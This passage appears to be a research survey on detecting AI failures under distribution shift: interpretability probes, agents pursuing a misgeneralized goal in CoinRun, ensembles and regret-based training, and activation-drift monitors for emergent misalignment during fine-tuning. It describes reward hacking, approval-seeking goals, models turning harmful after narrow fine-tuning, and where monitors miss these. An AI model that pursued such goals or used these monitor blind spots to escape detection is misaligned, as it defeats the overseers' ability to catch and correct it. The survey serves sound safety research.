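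The second method, value probing, needs no swaps once researchers have found the directions. They train a linear classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value from those directions. For a new prompt, the score is the classifier's probability for the most likely value. A probability of 0.98 suggests that the model has clearly computed the check, while 0.55 suggests that its activations lie between "yes" and "no".

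Both methods work without labels for the OOD inputs, but they need a set of ID examples that the model is known to have answered correctly and a hypothesis about how it solves the task. An ordinary correctness probe needs no such hypothesis, but its training data must also include wrong answers. For the price task, the hypothesis is so complete that a developer could calculate the right answer directly. The methods are more useful for a task such as naming a city's country, where the hypothesis is only that the model represents some country before it answers.

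### Results under shift

Huang and colleagues mainly tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks and ten shifts. One was the price task. In the other four, the model had to pick out the one name that a story does not repeat, name a city's country, answer multiple-choice questions, and obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. The shifts made the model less accurate but did not change how it should solve each task.

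The table gives AUROC for seven of the shifts, on test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. "Confidence" is the best of four versions. "Ordinary probe" is a linear classifier that predicts correctness from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

| Task and inputs | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, ID | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
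| Prices, lira signs | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Names, ID | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| Names, in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 | 0.61 |
| Countries, ID | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Countries, prompt in another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Countries, example cities from one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Multiple choice, ID | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Multiple choice, distracting extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
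| Harry Potter, ID | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Harry Potter, rephrased question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten shifts. On the price task, a developer who chose a method by its ID score would have picked the ordinary probe, whose AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.63 when the currency sign changed. Value probing was much less reliable and did worse than confidence on five of the seven shifts in the table.

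The advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence grew as the model became less accurate. In the country task, each prompt began with two example cities from the same country. When the examples were cities in Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both had an AUROC of 0.93. When they were cities in Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the AUROC of confidence fell to 0.74, but the AUROC of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

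Part of the improvement comes from choosing the right activations to probe. When Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary correctness probe on the activations that hold the causal variable, its AUROC on Chinese names rose from 0.61 to 0.81. With lira signs it rose only from 0.63 to 0.69, so the choice of activations does not explain all of the improvement.

The Harry Potter task is the closest to safety behaviour, because the model has to decline to answer, but the evidence for the method is weakest there. On longer passages, confidence did better than counterfactual simulation. On the rephrased question, counterfactual simulation did better, but by less than the variation between repeated tests.

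### A second test, on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied both methods to a less tidy task. Two openly available models wrote programs and then judged, with a single "yes" or "no", whether each program was correct. The researchers tried to predict whether these verdicts were right. They hypothesized only that some internal variable determines the verdict.

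| Model and inputs | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, ID | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, other programming languages | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, from contest problems to practical tasks | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| gpt-oss-20b, ID | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| gpt-oss-20b, other programming languages | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
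| gpt-oss-20b, from contest problems to practical tasks | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Value probing had a clear advantage only for Qwen3-Coder under a change of programming language. Even there, it mostly identified problems on which the model judges badly. Value probing's AUROC was about 0.62 when Campos and colleagues compared programs written for the same problem. All three trained methods for Qwen3-Coder did slightly worse than guessing when they were trained on contest problems and tested on practical tasks. When they were trained on practical tasks and tested on contest problems, counterfactual simulation reached 0.68 and value probing 0.70, but confidence reached 0.67 without any training.

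The experiment also suggests that a variable can control a model's answer without being a good predictor of its errors. At some layers of gpt-oss, swaps produced the expected verdict 91% to 95% of the time, but value probes trained on the same directions had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58 on other programming languages. Huang and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in early layers of Llama. They suggest that a model may compute an early variable correctly and still make a mistake later, in which case checking that variable cannot reveal the error.

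### Attention patterns and two possible rules

Both of these studies predicted mistakes on a task with a known right answer. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the problem of goals, because its models could learn either of two rules that fit the training data perfectly. The researchers trained 270 small transformers on the bracket task described earlier, in which a model can either check that brackets are correctly nested or just count them. The models had one to three layers, differed in their training settings and random seeds, and all reached at least 99% ID accuracy. Again, only a model that counts would accept the OOD sequences.

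Li and colleagues looked for a sign of the nesting rule in the models' attention heads, the components that determine how much each position in a sequence draws on the others. A sequence breaks the nesting rule wherever more brackets have closed than opened, as at the third and fourth brackets of "()))". A head might give each of those two brackets 0.4 of its attention and each of the first two 0.1, which separates the violations from the rest. They called a head hierarchical if it separated them, by giving the violations either more or less attention, on at least 80% of the relevant ID sequences.

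Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule on OOD data. Of the models that mostly followed the rule, 68% had such a head. This source-only signal indicates which rule a model learned, whereas loss barriers only separate models into groups.

However, in random splits of the models, the training settings alone were a better predictor. A classifier given only each model's depth, width and weight decay reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the head test. The head test was more useful when the researchers held out every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, which is like the situation of a developer with a new training recipe. Its AUROC was then 0.73, while the classifier based on settings fell to 0.54, about the level of guessing.

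### Removing the pattern

To test whether the hierarchical heads implement the nesting rule, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly. Models with heads that always attended to violations then followed the rule less. Other heads attended to violations only if the whole sequence ended with more closing than opening brackets, and otherwise attended to the remaining positions. Models with these heads followed the rule more closely after the change, so this attention pattern had made models follow the rule less, even though its presence predicted that they would follow it.

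ID accuracy fell by only 0.6 points on average, and the effect of the change on ID data was weakly correlated with its effect on OOD data (a correlation of 0.24). A developer therefore cannot conclude that a component is unimportant on OOD data because removing it did no harm on ID data.

Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that causal variables were the most reliable predictors, but they were predicting something different from Li and colleagues. Huang and colleagues predicted whether one model would answer a particular input correctly, and for that it helps to know whether the model's usual mechanism is working. Li and colleagues compared many models to predict which rule each had learned. A side effect of learning a rule can be good evidence that a model has learned it, even if the model does not need the side effect.

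Their second experiment used 79 language models with about 19 million parameters, which learned to turn statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main one. The two rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first rule produces a question starting with "Doesn't" and the second produces one starting with "Does". Having an attention head that focused on the main auxiliary in training sentences predicted that a model would follow the second rule, with an AUROC of 0.76. The models differed essentially only in their random seeds, so training settings cannot explain the result. The prediction was still modest, since 76% of the models with such a head followed the second rule, while the published figures imply that about 67% of all the models did. Removing the attention pattern had almost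 no effect on behaviour.

### Forecasting behaviour from the prompt

A developer can also train a probe to predict what the model is about to do without first finding a mechanism. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The probes predicted, for example, whether the model would refuse, break a required format or choose a particular answer after reasoning. The training labels came from the model's own recorded outputs, so nobody had to label the data by hand.

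Each probe made a forecast only when its confidence exceeded a threshold. Ashok and May set the threshold to the lowest value at which at least 90% of the forecasts on a validation set were right. On a mixture of malicious and harmless requests, the probe forecast whether the model would refuse or comply for about 83% of the prompts, and over 90% of those forecasts were right. Forecasts of whether the model would decline to answer an unanswerable question covered much less of the data, 15% of one dataset and 44% of another.

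These results come from prompts in the same datasets as the training prompts, and the 90% threshold is dependable only for prompts like those in the validation set. The tests on unseen datasets covered multiple-choice questions and sentiment, not refusals. The system returned the probe's forecast when the probe was confident and otherwise let the model reason. On 27 familiar datasets, this cut computation by 65% on average without lowering average accuracy. On unseen datasets, it cut computation by 81%, but accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points. The probes may have been overconfident on the unseen datasets, although the two averages cover different collections of datasets.

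The probes were also nearly useless for predicting whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong. Ashok and May suggest that a probe cannot detect an error if the model lacks the knowledge to recognize it. Forecasts were somewhat less accurate for longer outputs, which is a disadvantage for monitoring agents that work through many steps.

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes a forecaster that uses a single run of a reasoning model to estimate how consistently the model would behave if run again and how sensitive its behaviour is to changes in the input. Labelling the forecaster's training data requires running the model dozens to hundreds more times on each input.

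### What larger models would require

Researchers hope to apply the same methods to the most capable models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition to try this on strong mathematics models. Entrants receive an olympiad-level problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still succeed after the change. In early tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, an ordinary probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The competition's closing workshop is planned for December 2026.

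Researchers need to know the candidate rules to predict which one a model will follow. Even in the bracket task, they did not know all of them in advance. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 followed a third rule on OOD data, accepting any sequence that began with an opening bracket. These models did not use that rule on ID data, where it would have accepted half of the invalid sequences. A developer choosing between nesting and counting would have been wrong about all 18. Large models could have many more such rules. Huang and colleagues show that a partial hypothesis can still help. On multiple-choice questions, however, they knew only how models select an option, and the improvement over confidence was small (0.81 versus 0.77 with the distracting option).

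The model also has to use the same mechanism on the new inputs. In the bracket models, 77% of the heads that were hierarchical on ID data remained so on OOD data. Even a head that still separated violations from other positions could change its behaviour. A quarter of the heads that attended to violations in only some ID sequences attended to them consistently on OOD data. Counterfactual simulation has an advantage here because it tests the mechanism on each new input, but it can't give a warning until that input exists.

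These methods are harder to apply to goals. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an assistant's choices depend on what helps the user or on what an evaluator will approve. If the two coincide on every training prompt, any swap between those prompts that changes one also changes the other, so both hypotheses predict the same results. The developer would need prompts where the two differ. Attention patterns could distinguish the bracket rules without such prompts because checking the nesting requires tracking the order of the brackets, which counting does not. A goal might be detectable in the same way if pursuing it requires a calculation that the substitute goal does not, but researchers would have to know which calculation to look for.

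## An agent pursuing the wrong goal, and whether its uncertainty shows it

A developer could let the agent ask for help instead of looking for the mechanism behind its goal. If the agent is unsure what to do in an unfamiliar situation, a person could step in, and nobody would need to know in advance which wrong goal it had learned. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this on CoinRun, where the agent runs past a misplaced coin.

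### Seven signals and a random baseline

The researchers trained one agent with the coin at the far right. They trained a second, the "expert", with the coin in random places and used it in place of a human mentor. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever a signal crossed its threshold, the expert chose the action for that time step.

At each step, the agent gives every possible action a score, called a logit, converts the scores into probabilities, and uses those probabilities to pick an action at random. Five of the signals use the scores or probabilities, and the other two measure novelty.

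| Signal | The agent asks for help when |
|---|---|
| Maximum probability | its most probable action has a low probability |
| Maximum logit | its highest score is low |
| Sampled probability | the action it picked has a low probability |
| Sampled logit | the action it picked has a low score |
| Entropy | the probabilities are spread over many actions |
| Novelty of the image | the image is unlike those from training levels |
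| Novelty of the representation | its activations are unlike those from training levels |

For the novelty signals, the researchers applied Deep SVDD to activations from the agent's second-to-last layer. Deep SVDD trains a network to map familiar inputs into as small a sphere as possible. The further a new input lands from the centre, the more novel it counts as.

The researchers set the thresholds without labels from the new levels, using percentiles of each signal recorded on training levels. At the 20th percentile of maximum probability, for example, the agent asks on the 20% of training steps where it is least confident. On the new levels, the thresholds for the five action-based signals made the agent ask at almost exactly the intended rate. That is already discouraging, because the agent should have asked more often if moving the coin had made it less confident overall.

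The researchers compared the average reward the agent earned with each signal when it asked for help equally often. All five action-based signals improved on the unaided agent, even with very little help, and none was significantly better than the others. Novelty of the representation did clearly better than the action-based signals, and novelty of the image did only slightly better.

But asking the expert for help at random, with the same probability at every step, significantly outperformed the action-based signals and roughly matched the novelty signals. The expert helped because it knew to go for the coin, not because the signals timed the requests well.

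### Why the agent asked too late

With the action-based signals, the agent usually asked for help at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. In training, the coin was beside the wall and the level ended when the agent reached it, so the agent had never learned what to do at the wall if the level continued. A coin in the middle of a level was also new, but running right had always worked in that part of the level.

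Suppose an agent with four possible actions assigns a probability of 0.97 to "jump right" and 0.01 to each other action as it approaches the coin, which gives an entropy of 0.17. If it then assigns 0.25 to each action at the wall, the entropy is 1.39. An entropy threshold between these values would work as designed but produce a request only after the mistake. The agent's probabilities measure its uncertainty about which action to take, and that uncertainty can be low even when the agent has the wrong goal.

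Random requests avoid this problem by accident, because they are spread over the whole level and the expert sometimes takes over before the agent passes the coin. Requests based on the novelty of the representation were also spread out, but the researchers found no correlation between them and the appearance of the coin.

Other agents have behaved coherently in unfamiliar situations. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner. When they replaced the partner with one that chose a wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though its observations included the penalties it received. Brown and Young's maze agents also had largely consistent preferences, although nothing in training required consistency.

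Trinh and colleagues also tested whether better timing was possible. They trained two controllers on the new levels, using the true reward, to decide at each step whether the agent or the expert should act. Both did far better than every other method and even beat the expert acting alone. They are not a practical solution, though, because they need labels that a developer lacks.

| What the controller received | Help requested with the coin present | Help requested with the coin absent |
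|---|---|---|
| The image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| The agent's activations | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The controller that received images called on the expert when the coin appeared, while the one that received activations did so mostly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's activations do not represent the coin. This is plausible, because the agent could earn full reward in training without detecting the coin. If they are right, no signal computed from those activations could react to a misplaced coin. The evidence is indirect, however, since the controller may have relied on ledges just because they were an easier cue. Training a probe to locate the coin from the activations would be a more direct test.

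Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, followed this up by testing 23 methods in 19 environments, including video games and simulated robot arms. The CoinRun test changed the levels' difficulty but not the coin's position, so it was more about capability than goals. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. In 15 of the 19 environments, controllers trained on the new tasks did better when they received raw observations than when they received only the agent's internals or action probabilities.

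Danesh and colleagues also proposed a way to choose thresholds. They trained a weaker agent on fewer levels, let the original agent act as its expert on the training levels, and kept the threshold that worked best. This method requires knowing roughly how well the original agent will perform on the new tasks. It also seems unsuited to detecting wrong goals. The weaker agent fails because it is incompetent, so a threshold that detects its uncertainty might miss an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal.

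### Keeping several policies and deferring when they disagree

Shah and colleagues suggest a different source of uncertainty. Since more than one policy can fit the training data, they propose keeping many such policies, for example as an ensemble of separately trained networks, and deferring to people when the policies disagree. In CoinRun, a policy that seeks the coin and one that runs right would disagree as soon as the coin was placed somewhere else, so the agent would ask for help before making the mistake.

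They also point out two difficulties besides the computation required. Requiring unanimity may make the system request help too often. If each of ten policies departs from the rest on a different 1% of harmless steps, the system will request help on 10% of them. The alternative is to average the policies, weighted by how plausible each one is, but then the result depends heavily on the weights. If coin-seeking policies have a total weight of 5%, the system will probably run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

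The proposal is reliable only if the ensemble also contains a policy that competently pursues the intended goal. That policy will then disagree with the others at any step where they depart from the goal. If all the policies have learned the same wrong goal, they may never disagree.

An experiment with more than 1,000 maze agents suggests that retraining with different random seeds only sometimes produces agents that pursue different goals. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed. They then offered each agent a yellow gem and a line of another colour. When the line was red, most of the agents strongly preferred the gem. If the intended goal was to reach the line, most members of an ensemble would have shared the wrong goal. When the line was green, many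 agents chose the line and others chose the gem, so the members of an ensemble would probably have disagreed.

The likely reason is that images encode yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either colour channel. Agents that relied on the green channel would go for a green line, while those that relied on the red would prefer the yellow gem. Few people would have thought of "bright in the green channel" as a possible goal.

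Some goals are very rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If a developer had intended "reach the white object" and the true frequency of such agents were 1 in 512, an ensemble of ten would have about a 2% chance of including one. A 50% chance would require about 355 agents.

The same problem affects ensembles of models that grade answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that if *J* graders have errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ, and no consistent biases of their own, their expected disagreement is

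σ² · (1 − ρ) · (*J* − 1)/*J*.

If five graders each have an error variance of 1, their disagreement is 0.8 when their errors are independent and 0.08 when the correlation between errors is 0.9. The variance of their average error rises from 0.2 to 0.92. Correlated errors therefore make the ensemble look more certain while making its average less reliable.

Even a varied ensemble can miss a change that none of its members represent. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three networks to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a block. On a slippery floor, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, but disagreement among the networks fell to 0.77 times normal. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The networks largely ignored how the block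 had responded to earlier pushes, which would have revealed the slippery floor. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more diverse ensemble would help. The networks were making predictions rather than pursuing a goal, but their failure resembles that of a CoinRun agent whose activations do not represent the coin.

Another option is to search deliberately for different goals. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) did this in *CoinRun* with a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI. Their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward, and compared what it saw with its training levels. The method produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level.

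| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Pursues both candidate goals | 65.4% |
| Pursues the goal a person selected | 71.7% |

The agent with ordinary training got the coin in most levels, but mainly because the coin was in its path. Pursuing both goals helped without any labels, though this is possible only when the goals are compatible. The best result required a person to choose once between two images, which is very little labelling. The method still needed unlabelled levels with the coin elsewhere, and Armstrong and colleagues tested it in only one game, where the two candidate goals were easy to tell apart.

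### Warning signs in failing robots

Activations can contain a clearer warning when a model fails through incompetence. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studied OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts at five simulated tasks, but in only 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the image. The robot dropped objects, went for the wrong one or stopped making progress. These are capability failures, and nothing in the study suggests that the robot was competently pursuing another goal.

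The researchers tested how well several signals distinguish the last 15 steps before a failure from earlier steps in the same failed attempts. One was a probe trained on activations, and another used the difference between average activations in failed and successful attempts. The third, action disagreement, measured how much the robot's actions varied when the researchers shifted the image slightly.

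| Signal | Uses failure labels | AUROC, covered image | AUROC, shifted camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | yes | 0.972 | 0.689 |
| Difference of averages | yes | 0.654 | 0.635 |
| Action disagreement | no | 0.496 | not reported |

The probe was the only strong signal, and it relied on labels. Mahato and Ren trained it on attempts with a covered image, after recording which ones failed. When they applied it to a shifted camera without retraining, it lost most of its advantage over guessing.

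Even the figure of 0.972 is probably too optimistic. The test attempts began from the same starting positions as the training attempts, so the probe may have scored well partly because the situations were familiar from training. Failures were also rare among the steps, and the probe's average precision, roughly the share of flagged steps that came just before a failure, was only 35%. With the threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores on normal attempts, the probe gave 3.32 separate warnings per normal attempt.

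However, action disagreement is sometimes useful. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, made small random changes to the weights of another robot model, π0.5, and measured how much the actions of five versions differed. They set the threshold for flagging failures using only successful attempts at familiar tasks. Across 12 sets of shifted tasks, this disagreement detected failed attempts with an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for repeated samples from the unaltered model.

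Results varied widely between tasks. When Lee and Har moved the objects in one set of tasks, the two signals reached 0.961 and 0.943. In another set with moved objects, they reached only 0.640 and 0.484, although the robot failed in 79% of attempts. The signals may have done worse there because the robot confidently repeated memorized movements, a problem that Lee and Har mention in such models. If so, its failure was more like the CoinRun agent's than like ordinary confusion.

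*VLA-FAIL* (2026) notes that novel situations don't always lead to failure, so it combines a novelty score with a check on whether successive action plans are consistent. The consistency check might catch a confused robot, but a robot that steadily pursued a wrong goal would probably pass.

### Searching for levels that separate the goals

Developers can also look for situations that reveal a wrong goal before deployment, instead of waiting for the agent to become uncertain. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes training in which an adversary chooses the levels, looking for ones with high regret, which is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets.

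Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner of the maze in 99% of levels. A mouse that always goes to that corner gets 0.99 on average. Ordinary training that gets within 0.02 of the best possible average could produce this mouse. But an adversary could choose only levels with the cheese elsewhere, which would raise the mouse's average regret (the gap between its reward and the best possible reward) from 0.01 to 1. To reduce its regret, the mouse would have to learn to look for the cheese.

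The paper proves that a policy pursuing the wrong goal can be nearly optimal under ordinary training if levels that distinguish the goals are rare enough. It also proves that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum earns within ε of the best possible average on any mix of the levels available to the adversary. The second result assumes that training finds such a policy and that the agent can observe everything relevant about the level.

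The researchers tested the idea in three maze tasks, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Langosco and colleagues had needed only 2% in CoinRun, but in two of these mazes ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough. In the maze with cheese in the corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the intended goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. The best method, which could edit levels and was given the highest achievable reward in each, largely avoided the wrong goal in all three tasks, even at 0.001%.

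In practice, a developer usually has to estimate the highest achievable reward. The researchers used the agent's best result so far in each level. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training in a task where a mouse collects keys to open chests. Keys were usually scarce in training, so the mouse could do well by collecting as many as possible. In levels with many keys and few chests, it rarely earned a high reward by chance, so the estimate was too low and understated the mouse's regret.

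The adversary must also be able to reach distinguishing levels. If the training distribution contains none, it must create them, as one version did with a wider range of edits. Developers also need a reliable true reward on these levels, and that reward in effect labels every level the adversary finds.

Such a reward is easy to provide for cheese in a maze, but much harder for an assistant that may have learned to seek an evaluator's approval instead of the user's benefit. If the evaluator also supplies the reward, an approval-seeking assistant will have zero regret in situations where the evaluator is wrong, so the adversary will have no reason to choose them.

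## Activation drift when fine-tuning makes a language model misaligned

The CoinRun agent picked up the wrong goal while learning to play. A language model can also lose safety behaviour it already has if a developer fine-tunes it on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem and colleagues tried to detect this loss from changes in the model's activations during fine-tuning. Their monitor missed very few dangerous models but relied on earlier fine-tuning runs with known outcomes.

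### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a safety-trained model on code with security flaws. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, the model could then give harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". Other researchers later produced the same effect with other narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice. The failure is out-of-distribution in topic because the harmful answers appear on subjects the fine-tuning data doesn't cover.

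*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) gives a stricter definition. Fine-tuning must increase misaligned behaviour on prompts outside the subject of the training data, the harmful content must also lie outside that subject, and the change must not be a mere loss of ability. If a model fine-tuned on financial advice answered "I am bored" with a risky investment tip, it would not qualify, because the tip is still about finance. The paper also warns that misalignment rates are hard to compare across studies because they depend on the data, the model and the training set-up.

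*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and found it concentrated in models with more than 200 billion parameters. But Nghiem and colleagues produced it in models with 7 to 9 billion. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models learn the fine-tuning task before they become misaligned. In most cases, stopping early avoided misalignment and kept over 90% of the task performance. A monitor that detects the onset of misalignment could help a developer decide when to stop.

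### Measuring drift along seven traits

The monitor works in five steps:

1. Choose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence.
2. Before fine-tuning, ask the model 30 questions under each of five instructions that encourage a trait and five that discourage it. The difference between the two average activations, scaled to length 1, is the trait's direction.
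3. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, run the model on 115 neutral prompts and average its activations. The prompts cover subjects such as software design, loneliness and travel.
4. Measure how far this average has moved along each of the seven directions.
5. Give the seven numbers, called the drift vector, to a regressor that predicts the share of misaligned answers.

If *h*₀ is the average activation before fine-tuning, *h*ₖ the average at checkpoint *k* (a saved copy of the model) and *d* a trait's direction, the drift along that trait is

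(*h*ₖ − *h*₀) · *d* / ‖*h*₀‖.

Suppose *h*₀ has length 20 and its component along the harmlessness direction is 3. If that component falls to −1 during fine-tuning, the drift is −4/20, or −0.20.

Neutral prompts can be informative because fine-tuning changes activations in similar ways across topics. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reconstructed the activation changes on unrelated prompts from the main directions of change on the training prompts. With 128 directions, the reconstructed and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

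The main regressor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Nghiem and colleagues fitted one for each of four models, using 48 calibration runs in total. The calibration data consisted of flawed code, bad medical advice, ordinary maths problems, and mostly harmless conversations in which the assistant obeys a few harmful requests. To label each checkpoint, they asked it 72 open-ended questions and used GPT-4o to grade the answers. They excluded refusals, incoherent answers and unrelated code. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of the remaining answers were misaligned, and the monitor raised an alarm if the predicted share exceeded 6%.

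### Results on new data

The test used 468 checkpoints from 36 runs on three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. The number sequences did not make these models misaligned, so that dataset served as a harmless comparison. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and gave false alarms on 5 of the 251 others (2.0%).

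The table compares the monitor with signals that use no description of good or bad conduct. Principal components are the directions in which activations varied most across the calibration runs. A sparse autoencoder represents activations as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of these signals, the table gives the regressor that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints in the test, which gives them a slight advantage over the monitor.

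| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Size of the weight change, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Seven principal components | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Total size of the activation drift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
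| Size of the weight change, overall | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

These figures don't measure how well a signal would work without labels, because every row uses a regressor fitted to graded answers from the calibration runs. A developer without such runs could measure the size of the drift but would not know how much is dangerous. Even the AUROC depends on calibration, because a separate regressor for each model put the readings on a common scale.

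Training loss is probably a poor predictor of misalignment because it measures how well a model has learned its data, whatever the data teaches. A model can reach a low loss on both harmless maths problems and bad advice.

The choice of traits mattered. The monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for style, such as humour and formality, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions. But the seven trait directions overlap, so their numbers don't measure seven separate traits. The monitor still missed only 2.8% when it used honesty alone, and the most useful traits differed from model to model. A rise along the power-seeking direction is therefore weak evidence that a model has started to seek power.

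The main result also depends on the choice of regressor. Gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but gave false alarms on 11.6% of the others. A linear regressor missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and gave false alarms on 21.1% of the others. When Nghiem and colleagues compared the regressors on the calibration data alone, gradient boosting had a higher AUROC than the random forest (0.916 versus 0.889), so a developer might well have chosen it.

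The monitor rarely gave advance warning. In the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the misalignment in 16, earlier in 4 and later in 4. Its main advantage is that it takes less computation than a behavioural test, which requires the model to write answers and a second model to grade them. A developer could run the monitor at every checkpoint and run the full test only on those it flags.

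### Drift without misalignment

A single axis accounts for 78.6% of the variation among the final drift vectors of the calibration runs. Fine-tuning generally moved models along this axis towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. An alarm based on a model's position on the axis missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints.

Two runs of Llama 3.1 8B both moved about 0.49 along the axis, but the one trained on flawed code gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the one trained on subtly wrong advice gave 29.2%. Their full drift vectors differed. The table uses the axis's actual weights and two invented runs to show how different drift vectors can produce the same movement along the axis.

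| Trait | Weight on the axis | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Helpfulness | 0.52 | −0.15 | −0.35 |
| Honesty | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Corrigibility | 0.21 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Sycophancy | −0.22 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Power-seeking | −0.31 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Confidence | −0.31 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Position on the axis (weighted sum) | | −0.31 | −0.31 |

Run A has become less harmless, while run B has mainly become less helpful. A regressor given all seven numbers can treat the two runs differently if the calibration runs contain enough evidence about which pattern goes with misalignment.

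Harmless fine-tuning can also cause substantial drift. In Llama and Gemma, training on maths problems moved activations in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. To test whether distance alone could distinguish harmful from harmless fine-tuning, Nghiem and colleagues took stories endorsing reckless behaviour in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each of the same prompts. They fine-tuned each model on either the reckless or the safe stories.

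After fine-tuning on the reckless stories, 7.4% to 26.4% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model, compared with at most 0.5% after the safe stories. Yet the safe stories caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen. The seven-trait monitor still performed well overall, missing 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints with 0.9% false alarms, but it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints in Qwen.

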